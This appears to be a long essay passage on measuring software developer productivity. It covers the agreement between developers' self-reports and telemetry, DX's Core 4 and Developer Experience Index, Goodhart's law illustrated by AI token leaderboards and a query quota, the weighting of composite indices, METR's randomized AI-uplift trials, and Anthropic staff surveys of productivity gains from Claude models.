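DevEx relies heavily on what developers report, so it matters how closely their answers agree with telemetry. In *Mind the Gap*, Beller, Orgovan and colleagues (2020) asked Microsoft developers to rate their productivity from one to five stars every day for five weeks. Of the 1,066 people invited, 81 took part and submitted 1,479 ratings. Beller and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from records of the developers' computer activity.

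Time spent coding explained 7% of the variation in the ratings, and adding the time spent in every other kind of application raised that to 9%. Allowing each developer a personal baseline raised it to 34%, because some people give higher ratings than others. On otherwise identical days, the harshest and most generous raters were almost two and a half stars apart. Meeting data from calendars added nothing. The final model reached 47% by including the developers' own remarks about the day, such as whether they had slept well.

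In Beller and colleagues' study, automatic logs alone explained less than a tenth of the variation in self-reported productivity. The paper presents automatic measures as explaining almost half, but most of that 47% comes from knowing who gave the rating and from that person's answers to further questions.

The remarks do support one part of DevEx. Days with fewer interruptions than usual were rated about 0.6 of a star higher, and days with more interruptions about half a star lower. Days after a bad night's sleep were rated nearly 0.4 of a star lower.

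A weak match between ratings of a day's work and logged activity doesn't show which is wrong. Minutes spent in a code editor are a poor measure of productivity, so accurate ratings wouldn't follow them closely. Microsoft nevertheless began looking into coding time as a key metric for some teams because it was the best predictor among the logged activities, even though it left 93% of the variation unexplained.

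Agreement is much better when people report what they did rather than how well it went. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs* (Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues) compared one-day diaries kept by 25 Google engineers with the company's logs. On a scale from −1 (total disagreement) to 1 (total agreement), email scored 0.84, code review 0.81, meetings 0.74 and coding 0.69. For coding, the diaries and logs agreed about 85% of the time. The broadest category, time spent on any kind of development, scored only 0.45, or about 73% agreement.

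When Jaspan and colleagues looked into the worst mismatches, they found errors in both the engineers' own records and Google's data. Some engineers had forgotten to write things down or had been doing two things at once. Others had used tools that Google wasn't logging or attended meetings that weren't in the data. Forsgren told Orosz that when surveys and system data disagree, the surveys have been right more often than not. That may be true, but she was speaking from memory as a consultant and gave no count.

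Flow is harder to check. *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023) describes a study in which 18 engineers reported on their flow for five days. Whether they said they had been in flow depended partly on how the work had turned out. An engineer who fixed a fault described the time as flow, while similar work that ended in frustration didn't count. Logs don't record that judgement, so the researchers concluded that they couldn't measure flow from logs alone.

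The researchers settled for measuring focus, which they defined as a stretch in which an engineer's successive actions are closely related, such as editing code, looking up its documentation and then building it. They trained a model on about 12 million work sessions to learn which actions belong together. They then compared its results with diaries from 51 more developers, and DX's *Measuring Developer Flow and Friction* describes the agreement as high. This comparison slightly overstates the measure's accuracy, because the researchers also used the diaries to choose its settings. They also set out to compare the measure with a quarterly survey that asks engineers how often they felt focused or in flow over the past three months.

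Comparisons of this kind cover only people who agree to take part. In *Identifying Factors Contributing to Bad Days for Software Developers* (2024), a Microsoft study, 131 of 214 survey respondents let the researchers examine their telemetry, and the other 83 may well have had different kinds of bad day.

Developers can therefore report fairly accurately what they did today, but their ratings of their own productivity are closer to a record of how the day felt. Whether they can judge how much AI speeds them up is a separate question, which experiments have tested.

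### From three dimensions to one score

Executives wanted something simpler than DevEx. In its announcement of the DX Core 4, DX says they kept asking Noda exactly what to measure, and he answered, "It depends." Noda and Laura Tacho, DX's chief technology officer, introduced the Core 4 in 2024 as a fixed list of measures meant to combine SPACE, DevEx and the DORA delivery metrics.

The Core 4 has four headings, each with one main measure. Speed is the number of pull requests per engineer. Effectiveness is the Developer Experience Index, or DXI. Quality is the share of released changes that cause a failure. Impact is the share of engineers' time spent on new features rather than upkeep. The Core 4 shows the four side by side as a dashboard. It follows most of the SPACE rules, since it includes a perceptual measure and sets quality against speed. However, Storey had said that she and her colleagues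 didn't recommend counting pull requests per engineer, which is its main measure of speed. DX tells customers never to apply that count to individuals and always to set it against the other measures.

The DXI is the average of 14 survey questions, according to Neward's notes on *Frictionless*, a 2025 book by Forsgren and Noda. The questions cover topics such as deep work, code review, documentation, ease of release and collaboration between teams. DX asks them every three or six months.

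The index appeals to finance directors because it converts a higher score into time saved, which they can price. DX's *Developer Experience Index* estimates that each extra point saves 13 minutes per developer per week, or about ten hours a year. At that rate, a company of 500 developers that raised its score by five points would save about 540 hours a week, the working time of 13 or 14 people.

The rate has varied. Noda and Tacho's *The One Number You Need to Increase ROI per Engineer* gives a 0.7% gain in efficiency per point, which is about 17 minutes of a 40-hour week. Noda told LeadDev that the gain was about ten minutes. Depending on which figure is used, the same five points are worth 10 to 17 developers. A rate may reasonably change as data accumulate, but a company using it to justify a budget would want to know how uncertain it is.

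The evidence for the rate is a correlation between developers' answers to DX's survey questions about friction in their work and their own estimates of the percentage of time they lose to inefficiency. Noda and Tacho report correlations of 0.52 to 0.79 between the index and five outcomes, including time lost, in a sample of 514. Developers who complain of slow builds and poor documentation would probably also say that they lose time. None of this evidence comes from raising a company's score by five points and then timing the work.

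"Share of time lost to inefficiency" is also much vaguer than the quantities that engineers at Google reported accurately. Those engineers recorded their activities on the day they happened, and even then their reports were least accurate for the broadest category.

Kent Beck, who created Extreme Programming, raised another doubt in *Developer Productivity Metrics*, an interview with Noda that DX paid for. He asked how many developers have ever worked in a really effective environment. Somebody who has only known slow tools may think an hour's delay is normal and report no loss. Noda called the point fair, but replied that people know what frustrates them and that DX compares their answers with objective measures such as throughput. That is a good defence of using the survey to find problems, but it does little to support the 13-minute figure, which requires the size of the loss to be right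 as well as its direction.

### Can developer experience be one number after all?

The 2023 paper states that developer experience "cannot be boiled down to a single metric or dimension". Its first author has since co-written a document whose title includes the phrase "the one number you need". Taken literally, the two contradict each other.

DX's practice is closer to the paper than its title suggests. DX scores and tracks all 14 items separately and recommends the index as one of four main measures. The paper also recommends a few overall measures alongside the detailed ones, and a survey average serves that purpose at least as well as a single question about how productive people feel. Noda and Tacho correctly add that the average is steadier than any single item, since a bad week for documentation barely moves a mean of 14 answers. Noda also gave Beck a practical reason. The main customer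 is often the head of a company's tools team, who has to show the rest of the business that the money was well spent, and one trend is easier to defend than 14.

These arguments justify using the index to track whether friction is rising or falling, but not a fixed conversion from points to minutes, because a plain average weights every question equally. A company can gain one point overall by raising either its documentation score or its deep-work score by 14 points, and by DX's rate each saves 13 minutes per developer per week. But *DevEx in Action* found that deep work and engaging work have the most potential to improve developer outcomes. If documentation is cheaper to improve than deep work, a company that follows the index will spend its money there and may recover much less time than DX's rate predicts.

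## Is it true that no single metric captures productivity?

The belief that no single metric captures productivity underlies both SPACE and DevEx, and is older than either framework. Ciera Jaspan and Caitlin Sadowski argue in "No Single Metric Captures Productivity" that no metric covers everything that matters in a developer's work, and that the search for one does harm. The essay is a chapter of *Rethinking Productivity in Software Engineering*, edited by Sadowski and Zimmermann (2019).

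They begin with a story from Apple, where the managers of the Lisa computer project started tracking how many lines of code each developer added in early 1982. One week Bill Atkinson, the main designer of the user interface, rewrote part of the graphics software to run better and removed about 2,000 lines, which made his count for the week negative. The managers then stopped asking for the figure.

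That story only shows that lines of code are a bad measure. The chapter's broader claim depends on three arguments, which have different consequences. The first is that productivity has several outcomes with no common unit. The second is that people game a measure once it becomes a target. The third is that a manager can't work out from one number what to fix.

### Outcomes without a common unit

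A count of code contributions covers only what Jaspan and Sadowski call "a thin slice" of a developer's work. Even for coding alone, we may not be able to tell from a count who is more productive. Suppose one developer makes a few excellent contributions, while another makes many, some of them faulty, and may later repair the faults. Jaspan and Sadowski say that who is more productive depends on the project. This seems right, since the prolific developer would suit a team building a prototype for next week's demonstration but not one writing pacemaker software.

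Two teams can sometimes be ranked without a common unit. If one team delivers more than the other, with fewer faults and happier staff, it ranks higher however the outcomes are weighted. But when one team is ahead on speed and the other on quality, anyone who ranks them has to decide how much speed a given amount of quality is worth, because the measurements alone don't determine that.

The argument therefore shows that a single productivity score always contains a judgement about what matters, but not that every such judgement is arbitrary. Jaspan and her Google colleague Collin Green come close to saying this in *Measuring Productivity* (2025), which treats a productivity measure as a model. All models leave things out, and they object to those that leave out something important. They recommend measuring several outcomes in several ways.

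Part of that advice would hold even if productivity had a common unit. DX's *Google's principles for measuring developer productivity* quotes Jaspan and Green recommending more than one measure of speed, because two measures that move in opposite directions are a sign that something needs investigating.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the familiar version about measures and targets.

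By the spring of 2026, some large technology companies that wanted their staff to use AI had rankings of employees by the number of tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Customers usually pay by the token, so token counts are easy to collect.

A Meta employee built an unofficial ranking of coworkers' AI token use called "Claudeonomics", which gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that usage on it passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million for each of Meta's roughly 85,000 employees. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The ranking came down two days after The Information reported on it,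 and Meta says its creator made that decision.

Amazon employees also had a leaderboard, KiroRank. Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, relays a Financial Times report that employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb it. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway. Employees told 404 Media that they had cheated, one after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We may be flying blind'*, and told Fortune that it discourages using token counts to measure developers' productivity. In its engineering guidelines of 27 October, Amazon warns that using more tokens doesn't mean delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing'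 to look productive*.

The Amazon case suggests that a measure can become a target without any official reward if employees believe that somebody important is looking at it.

But tokens were a poor measure of productivity before anyone gamed them. A company pays for tokens, so ranking employees by how many they use is like a haulage firm ranking its drivers by how much diesel they burn. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) makes a similar point about companies that boast of 90% adoption of AI tools. It calls adoption "a procurement outcome, not a productivity outcome". These companies would be measuring the wrong thing even if every employee behaved honestly. An example of Goodhart's law has to be a measure that had some value and lost it when it became a target.

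The clearest case comes from a Chinese medical device maker that Gong, Li and Pu, of the University of Hong Kong, call MedTech Corp. The company had built an AI assistant that could write a market research report in a few minutes, but most employees ignored it. On 31 March 2025, the chief executive's office ordered all employees outside the production line to make at least 200 queries a month. Those who made fewer than 180 got a warning the first time and a 200 yuan fine if it happened again.

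The logs show that a large share of employees made exactly 200 queries. Usage was low early in the month and surged in the last few days, and some people asked the same question repeatedly. Employees complained about the time this took, and in July the company lowered the target to 100. After that, they clustered at 100, but the end-of-month rush shrank, people repeated questions less often, and more of the queries were related to work.

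Gong and colleagues also found that, in a group of sales staff, those who made more queries tended to sell less, while those who made more work-related queries tended to do better. This is only a correlation, and people who were already selling badly may have had more time to fill their query quota or more reason to please the head office. The July change is better evidence, because the same company relaxed the pressure and the quality of the queries improved, though employees may also have been getting used to the tool.

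MedTech's query count was accurate throughout, and employees logged as making 200 queries had made 200. But the pressure had damaged the connection between the count and useful work. Goodhart's law is therefore about how people use a number, and it may not apply to a number that nobody has reason to manipulate.

Staff can still game a dashboard of five targets, though it takes more effort than gaming one if improving one target tends to worsen another. Choosing a better metric helps more, but is also only a partial fix. Fortune (2026) quotes the head of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, suggesting that companies rank engineers by output instead of token use. Output is harder to fake, but ranking engineers by it still gives them a reason to choose easy work and avoid helping colleagues.

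Meta's targets for AI-written code have the same weakness. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes internal documents that set a goal for the first half of 2026 that 65% of engineers in some teams would use AI to write more than three quarters of the code they committed. An engineer could reach that share by asking AI for longer code than the job needs, or by having it make small edits that would be quicker to type by hand.

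Usage metrics may also affect who loses their job. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its decision to lay off about 8,000 people. According to Fortune (2026), they allege that Meta used token-usage dashboards, among other data, to decide whom to lay off, and that this counted against people on medical or family leave. Meta rejects the claims, according to People Matters. If the allegation is true, the figures could have been accurate but still wrong for this purpose, since people on leave use no tokens.

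### Working out what to fix

Jaspan and Sadowski also argue that a manager can't act on a single score. They imagine a formula that combines a code change's complexity, size and test coverage with the time it took. If one change scores 24 and another 37, nobody can tell from the scores why they differ or how the developer could get a higher one next time. Developers may also distrust a score that makes no intuitive sense to them.

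This is a good objection to giving managers only one score, but it doesn't make the score meaningless. A company's annual profit is meaningful even though it doesn't show shareholders which shop to close or which product to drop. Managers who want to know that look at more detailed accounts.

More measures don't automatically solve the manager's problem either. Amy Ko, in another chapter of Sadowski and Zimmermann, imagines a company that can measure every dimension of its developers' work perfectly. Its managers would still need a theory of why productivity had fallen, and a wrong theory could lead them to make things worse. They could test theories with experiments, but that would require two nearly identical teams, which Ko says from experience are almost always impossible to create. By the time the managers had an explanation, the team would have changed as people joined and left. Ko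 would rather spend the money on good managers who talk to their staff.

Ko is probably too pessimistic about data, since Google does use it to make improvements. But her thought experiment shows that neither a dashboard nor a single number fully explains what it measures. A dashboard comes closer by showing where to look.

Jaspan and Sadowski describe a team at Google that hoped to show that testing more of the code leads to fewer bugs. It compared test coverage across teams with the number of bugs they reported, and found no correlation. The result was hard to explain, because careful teams may report more of their bugs, and some projects with little testing may have been prototypes whose bugs nobody recorded. Even together, the two measures didn't show whether more testing reduces bugs.

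In practice, Jaspan and Sadowski use single figures when the question is narrow enough. One Google team wanted to know whether splitting work into smaller changes made reviews faster. It tried counting changes and lines per week, rejected both as meaningless, and settled on the time taken to commit code divided by the number of lines changed. Lines of code worked well as the denominator here, although it had failed as a measure of Atkinson's productivity.

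Google also estimates the return on speeding up builds, which turn source code into a working program. Suppose 500 developers each lose 12 minutes a day waiting for builds, or 100 hours in total, and faster machines would halve the wait. If an hour of a developer's time costs $60, the company would save $3,000 a day. If the machines cost $1,200 a day, the company would get back $2.50 for every dollar it spends on them. The calculation combines the value of the time saved and the cost of the machines in one ratio that a manager can act on directly.

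### Wheat and haircuts

The build calculation works because both sides are in dollars. Economists use the same method to add up everything a country produces. Suppose an economy produces 100 tonnes of wheat at $200 a tonne and 1,000 haircuts at $15 each, for a total of $35,000. The next year it produces 90 tonnes of wheat and 1,400 haircuts, which are worth $39,000 at the old prices. Output has grown by about 11%, even though the country grew less wheat and the two products are not directly comparable.

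The prices act as weights. A tonne of wheat counts for about as much as thirteen haircuts, a ratio set by buyers and sellers rather than by statisticians. If people valued haircuts much more highly than $15, they would buy more of them until the next one was worth about that much. Real markets fall short of this ideal, but the reasoning still gives statisticians a defence of their weights that the designer of a productivity score usually lacks.

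Prices measure output better for some goods and services than for others. When a product improves, statisticians have to separate the better quality from any change in price. The World Economic Forum (2019) gives the example of cars with parking sensors. Treating such a car as cheaper than its sticker price raises measured output, but nobody knows quite how to make that adjustment for a satellite navigation app. The adjustment is harder still for the work of doctors and consultants. A patient's longer life, for example, depends on diet and living conditions as well as medicine. A Brookings analysis of whether official statistics understate productivity growth points to free services, such as internet search, which are very useful but mostly don't appear in national output.

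Much of a software developer's work belongs with these difficult cases, because code reviews and clear explanations to new colleagues have no market price. But a company can find out what an hour of its developers' time costs, and often what it loses when its service fails, so it may be able to defend some weights but not others.

Critics of combined measures often cite a 2009 report on how governments should measure economic performance and social progress, which Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi wrote for the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy. The three economists argued against combining people's present well-being and whether it can last into one measure. They compared this to a car meter that adds the car's speed to the amount of petrol left in the tank. The sum would be useless to a driver, who needs to see both figures.

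The car analogy is persuasive and fits software well, since the payments team that adopted coding agents was moving faster while its ability to check its work was running out. But some combined measures are useful. Many cars use the petrol left in the tank and the rate at which the car burns it to show how far the driver can go before refuelling, and the driver can use that one number to judge whether the car will reach the next town. The imaginary meter is useless because it adds kilometres per hour to litres. Stiglitz and colleagues also recommended that statistical offices publish the information people need to build their own combined indices, so they did not oppose all such indices.

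In "Mashup Indices of Development", Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, defines a mashup as a composite index whose maker had little guidance from theory or practice in choosing what to include and how to weight it. A price-weighted total isn't a mashup, because economic theory gives a reason for the weights. Ravallion wanted index makers to spell out the trade-offs their formulas imply, since readers seldom notice them. In a related paper he examined the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to rank countries by income, schooling and life expectancy. Under the formula introduced in 2010, a poor country could see life expectancy fall and still improve its score with a small rise in income, a trade-off few people would accept if asked directly.

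In 2008, the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook on composite indicators that gives a procedure for addressing such worries. It recommends that designers start with a theory of what they are measuring, check how the components are related, explain their weights, and test whether the results hold up when the weights and other choices change. It also notes that leaving the components unweighted gives them equal weights, a choice that needs as much justification as any other.

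### Two teams that swap places

A small example shows why the weights need testing. Two teams of equal size work for the same company. In one quarter, Team A delivers more features, which we'll assume are equally valuable, and Team B's service is down for fewer hours. The company scores each result, setting its own average at 100. Each feature above the average of 20 adds five points, and every three hours of outage above the average of six subtracts ten points.

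| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Features delivered | 28 | 20 |
| Hours of outage | 12 | 3 |
| Output score | 140 | 100 |
| Reliability score | 80 | 110 |
| Index with equal weights | 110 | 105 |
| Index with 40% on output and 60% on reliability | 104 | 106 |

Team A wins with equal weights, but giving reliability slightly more weight puts Team B ahead. The ranking switches when output has about 43% of the weight. A director who had already decided to promote Team A's leader could choose equal weights, call them neutral and never mention that other weights favor Team B.

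The choice of formula matters too. The OECD handbook discusses multiplying scores instead of adding them, so that a very high score on one measure can't fully make up for a very low score on another. If the company multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, Team A's lead shrinks from five points to about one.

The percentages also don't show how much feature work the company is trading against an hour of outage. An hour of outage cancels out two thirds of a feature under equal weights and a whole feature under the 40–60 split. Hardly anyone has an opinion about whether reliability deserves 50% or 60%, but people in the company may well know what an outage costs.

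Suppose a feature earns $12,000 and an hour of outage loses $9,000. Team A has then produced $228,000 of value and Team B $213,000. If an hour of outage loses $15,000 instead, Team A's figure drops to $156,000 and Team B's to $195,000. The teams tie when an hour of outage loses just under $10,700. The directors can now argue productively, because they disagree about a fact that the finance department can investigate. If the department's best estimate is $10,000, give or take $3,000, the directors should admit that the two teams are too close to rank.

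The weights matter only because each team is ahead on some measure. A third team with 18 features and five hours of outage would rank below Team B under any weights, so the company could rank those two teams without an index.

### When one number is legitimate

Nobody should expect one number to capture everything about productivity, but a single number can legitimately answer a question about it if it meets four conditions.

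A single productivity metric has to measure a defined quantity. Lutz Prechelt's chapter in the book edited by Sadowski and Zimmermann shows that the claim that some programmers are "ten times" as productive as others can mean several different things. Prechelt uses data from 73 programmers who each wrote a small program to solve the same problem. The slowest took 105 times as long as the fastest. Among those who used Java, the ratio was 17. Comparing a typical member of the fastest tenth with a typical member of the slower half gives 5 for Java and 11 for all the languages together. All four ratios are correct, but quoting one without its definition tells the reader almost nothing.

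The components of a single metric need a common unit or weights that someone has justified. Dollars, hours and kilometres all work as units if the conversion into them is sound. DX's Developer Experience Index converts its points into minutes, but the conversion rate is its weakest part. If the only available weights are a matter of opinion, the honest course is to publish the components and show how much the result changes under other reasonable weights.

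The number also needs a stated purpose. Jaspan and Sadowski describe a Google team that wanted to measure how modular its code was, meaning how cleanly it was divided into separate parts. After some discussion, it became clear that the team wanted to know whether developers worked faster after a change it had made, so it needed a measure of speed. A figure chosen for one purpose can mislead in another. Token use, for instance, is worthless for ranking engineers but sensible to track for a company worried about its bills. A consultant at Bain told AP, in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026), that many of the firm's clients saw their token costs double almost every other month.

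Finally, nobody should attach a direct reward or punishment to the number. Kent Beck writes in *Bad news* that people start gaming metrics as soon as the metrics have consequences, which takes effort away from the work. This condition is the hardest to meet, because people seldom calculate a number that will have no consequences. A company's estimate of how fast its AI research is moving, for example, can matter to investors and regulators even if no employee's bonus depends on it.

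Companies can reduce gaming by separating the number from rewards. They can report figures for large groups, keep them out of performance reviews and have somebody with no stake in the result do the measuring. Switching to a better measure is less reliable. If MedTech replaced its quota with one for work-related queries, which did correlate with better sales, its employees would have a reason to make pointless queries that look like work, and that would spoil the more useful of its two measures.

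## What do experiments and staff surveys show that one speedup figure hides?

The most direct way to find out whether AI speeds people up is to randomly assign which of their tasks they can use it on. METR ran such a trial in the first half of 2025 and found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, a figure that people have cited widely since.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to open-source projects averaging more than a million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

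Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 of them with AI allowed. They reported their own times, including time spent on changes reviewers requested, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

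The 19% slowdown is adjusted for task difficulty. In the raw averages, tasks with AI available took 34% longer, but the developers' own forecasts suggest that those tasks were also slightly harder. The confidence interval for the 19%, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2% to 39% longer.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite. Becker and colleagues asked the developers to estimate the result before and after the work, and asked outside experts to predict it.

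| | Time per task with AI | Equivalent task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting | 39% less | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, predicting | 38% less | 1.61 |
| The developers, before starting | 24% less | 1.32 |
| The developers, after finishing | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecast times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged the effect of AI. Similarly, developers at Google and Microsoft reported what they had done fairly accurately but rated their own productivity much less reliably.

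Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, nearly 30% of all the hours in the study, at a resolution of about ten seconds. After they dropped recordings that were broken, didn't match the reported times or showed a developer breaking the rules, 84 hours from 74 tasks remained. With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more. Waiting took only about 4% of their time, while reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so most of the suggestions they prompted for, waited for and read went unused.

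Using AI was optional, so a developer who could judge accurately when it would help should never have been slower with it. Any explanation of the slowdown must therefore account for why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of the code, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information about unwritten conventions. They caution that the trial was too small to test each cause properly.

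### How to misread 19%

Becker and colleagues warn readers against taking the figure as a verdict on AI coding tools. At least two of the five causes they give for the slowdown, the developers' familiarity with the code and its size, don't apply to someone starting a new program or working in an unfamiliar one. The tools slowed developers down more on the issues they knew best. The study also used models from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues wrote at the time that better ones might soon speed up these same developers.

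The study is still relevant even though its tools are out of date. The slowdown was specific to certain models, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what happened reflects people's judgement, which new models don't automatically fix. Kwa attributes part of the gap to inexperience with AI, which would make it less of a worry at Anthropic. That may be right, but the trial offers little support for it. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with it.

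The figure also measures only time. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the study. A person might sensibly accept a task that takes 19% longer if it is less tiring, and a manager who follows the SPACE framework would want to know that. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether this trade-off explained any of the slowdown.

The trial had some check on quality, because the projects' own reviewers had to approve the work, and pull requests looked similar with and without AI. But it timed only the developers, not the reviewers, and left out everything the developers do besides programming. Because the developers chose their tasks before random assignment, the trial also couldn't detect any gain from taking on work they couldn't have done without AI.

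Fixing the tasks in advance also had a large benefit. Earlier field experiments measured lines of code, commits or pull requests, and found gains of 14% to 51%. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a big productivity gain even though the work took longer. This is one reason to be careful with Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code.

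### When developers won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools and more people. Six months later it concluded that it couldn't trust the data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. The 57 developers who took part included 10 from the first trial and worked on more than 800 tasks.

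In METR's (2026) raw results, the 10 returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Those are task speedups of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include slowdowns.

METR thinks both figures probably understate the gain. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it.

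An experiment can miss a large speedup if developers leave out the jobs that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take twenty hours each by hand but two hours each with an agent. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 2.8. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment measures a speedup of exactly 1, even with honest reporting and accurate timing.

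Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Coding agents caused another kind of problem, because people do other work while an agent runs. A developer might have two tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With agents, each task takes three hours from start to finish, but the developer runs them side by side and finishes both in three hours. The task speedup is therefore 0.67, even though the developer did four hours' worth of work in three. Recording the minutes of attention each task received would avoid this mismatch, but several developers told METR they found that hard to do.

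METR also noticed differences in quality. Some developers said the number of tests and amount of documentation they wrote depended on whether they had AI. The second trial's estimates cover only time, even though the work being timed wasn't always the same with and without AI.

METR judges that the selection effects influenced a minority of developers and tasks, and it calls its data only very weak evidence for how much the speedup has grown. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR is more confident about the direction and says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration".

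*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalyzes the same data. It estimates a 6% speedup across the whole sample, and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted, before the coin flip, would go much faster with AI. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. Developers thus seem to have some ability to predict which tasks AI helps with, which makes it more plausible that the tasks they withheld were the ones with the largest gains. But these estimates are still far below the twofold or fourfold speedups that people self-report, and only an experiment that included the missing tasks could show how much higher they would be.

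Kwa argues that the refusals are evidence that uplift has become so large that developers' preferences prevent METR from measuring it. But the developers in the first trial also liked AI, and they were slower with it. A refusal shows that people would rather not work without AI, which may be because it is much faster or because it spares them the dull parts.

The 18% figure circulated despite these cautions. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts claiming that METR's new research showed an 18% productivity boost. The figure came from ten people, and it is a cut in time, which would mean about 22% more work per hour. METR had published it while explaining why it was unreliable.

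### One task, two models

METR considered several replacements, including shorter and better-paid experiments, and assigning each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. It also considered giving everyone the same task, which it has since tried.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Such a script gives an existing AI model extra training for a particular purpose, so the task is a small piece of real AI research. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

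This design prevents participants from withholding the tasks they expect AI to be good at. It also doesn't require anyone to work without AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to refuse to take part. Because it counts active human time, it excludes the hours when an agent works and the person does something else.

But the pilot compared one AI model with another, so 1.8 is the speedup from Fable 5 over Opus 4.6, not over working without AI. If people do this task twice as fast with Opus 4.6 as with no AI, they would do it about 3.6 times as fast with Fable 5. If Opus 4.6 gave no help, Fable 5's speedup over unaided work would be 1.8, and if Opus 4.6 slowed people down, it would be less. The comparison is still useful to a company that wants to know what a new model adds, since its staff already have the old one. Comparing the present with a world without AI would take another experiment, which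 would run into the refusals again.

The ratio also depends on the target chosen. METR used the result that Opus 4.6 users reached after eight hours. If most of them found the easy improvements in the first three hours and then got stuck, a Fable 5 user with one good idea might pass that result early, and the speedup would look enormous. If the target were the Opus 4.6 users' three-hour result, the two groups might take nearly the same time to reach it. A single ratio can't describe both comparisons or show how much further the Fable 5 users got in their remaining 3.6 hours.

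A script's running time is an unusually clear measure of performance, but a fast script can be hard for colleagues to understand or change. The 1.8 figure also leaves out the cost of running the agents, which could be higher for the newer model. Because METR chose the problem, the pilot didn't test judgement in choosing goals, where Claude still lags behind skilled people.

METR wanted to avoid this kind of artificiality in 2025. Becker and colleagues criticised an earlier experiment in which developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI, partly because the task was unlike most programming and probably resembled a lot of the AI's training data. Optimising a fine-tuning script is much closer to real work, but it is still one task. The fine-tuning results also come from a pilot, published as a research note, which METR reviews less than its main papers.

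### What Anthropic's staff reported

Surveys avoid the difficulty of making people work without AI, because respondents only have to imagine doing so. Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and reported the results in its *System Card* (2026), the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Staff estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to the passage quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026).

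As multipliers, these estimates range from 1.3 to 8, with a mean of about 2.5 and a median of 2. The survey had 16 respondents. If all of them gave an estimate and one person said 700%, leaving out that person would cut the mean from 152% to about 115%. A reader who sees only the mean can't tell how much one answer raised it. The median is less sensitive to a single extreme answer, but a reader who sees only the median can't tell that one respondent estimated about 30% more output with the model and another estimated eight times as much. These two people may do very different work, or they may judge their productivity very differently.

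Anthropic's next survey figures were higher. Kwa cites a median self-reported uplift of 4x in March 2026. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, drew on a Slack poll of 130 people and also referred to a fourfold productivity uplift. Redwood Research asked what this meant. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as well off without its AI tools if each member of its technical staff could magically do four hours of work in every hour, which is a very strong claim about researcher uplift. The effect on overall progress is normally smaller, and the system card put it at well under 2x for Anthropic.

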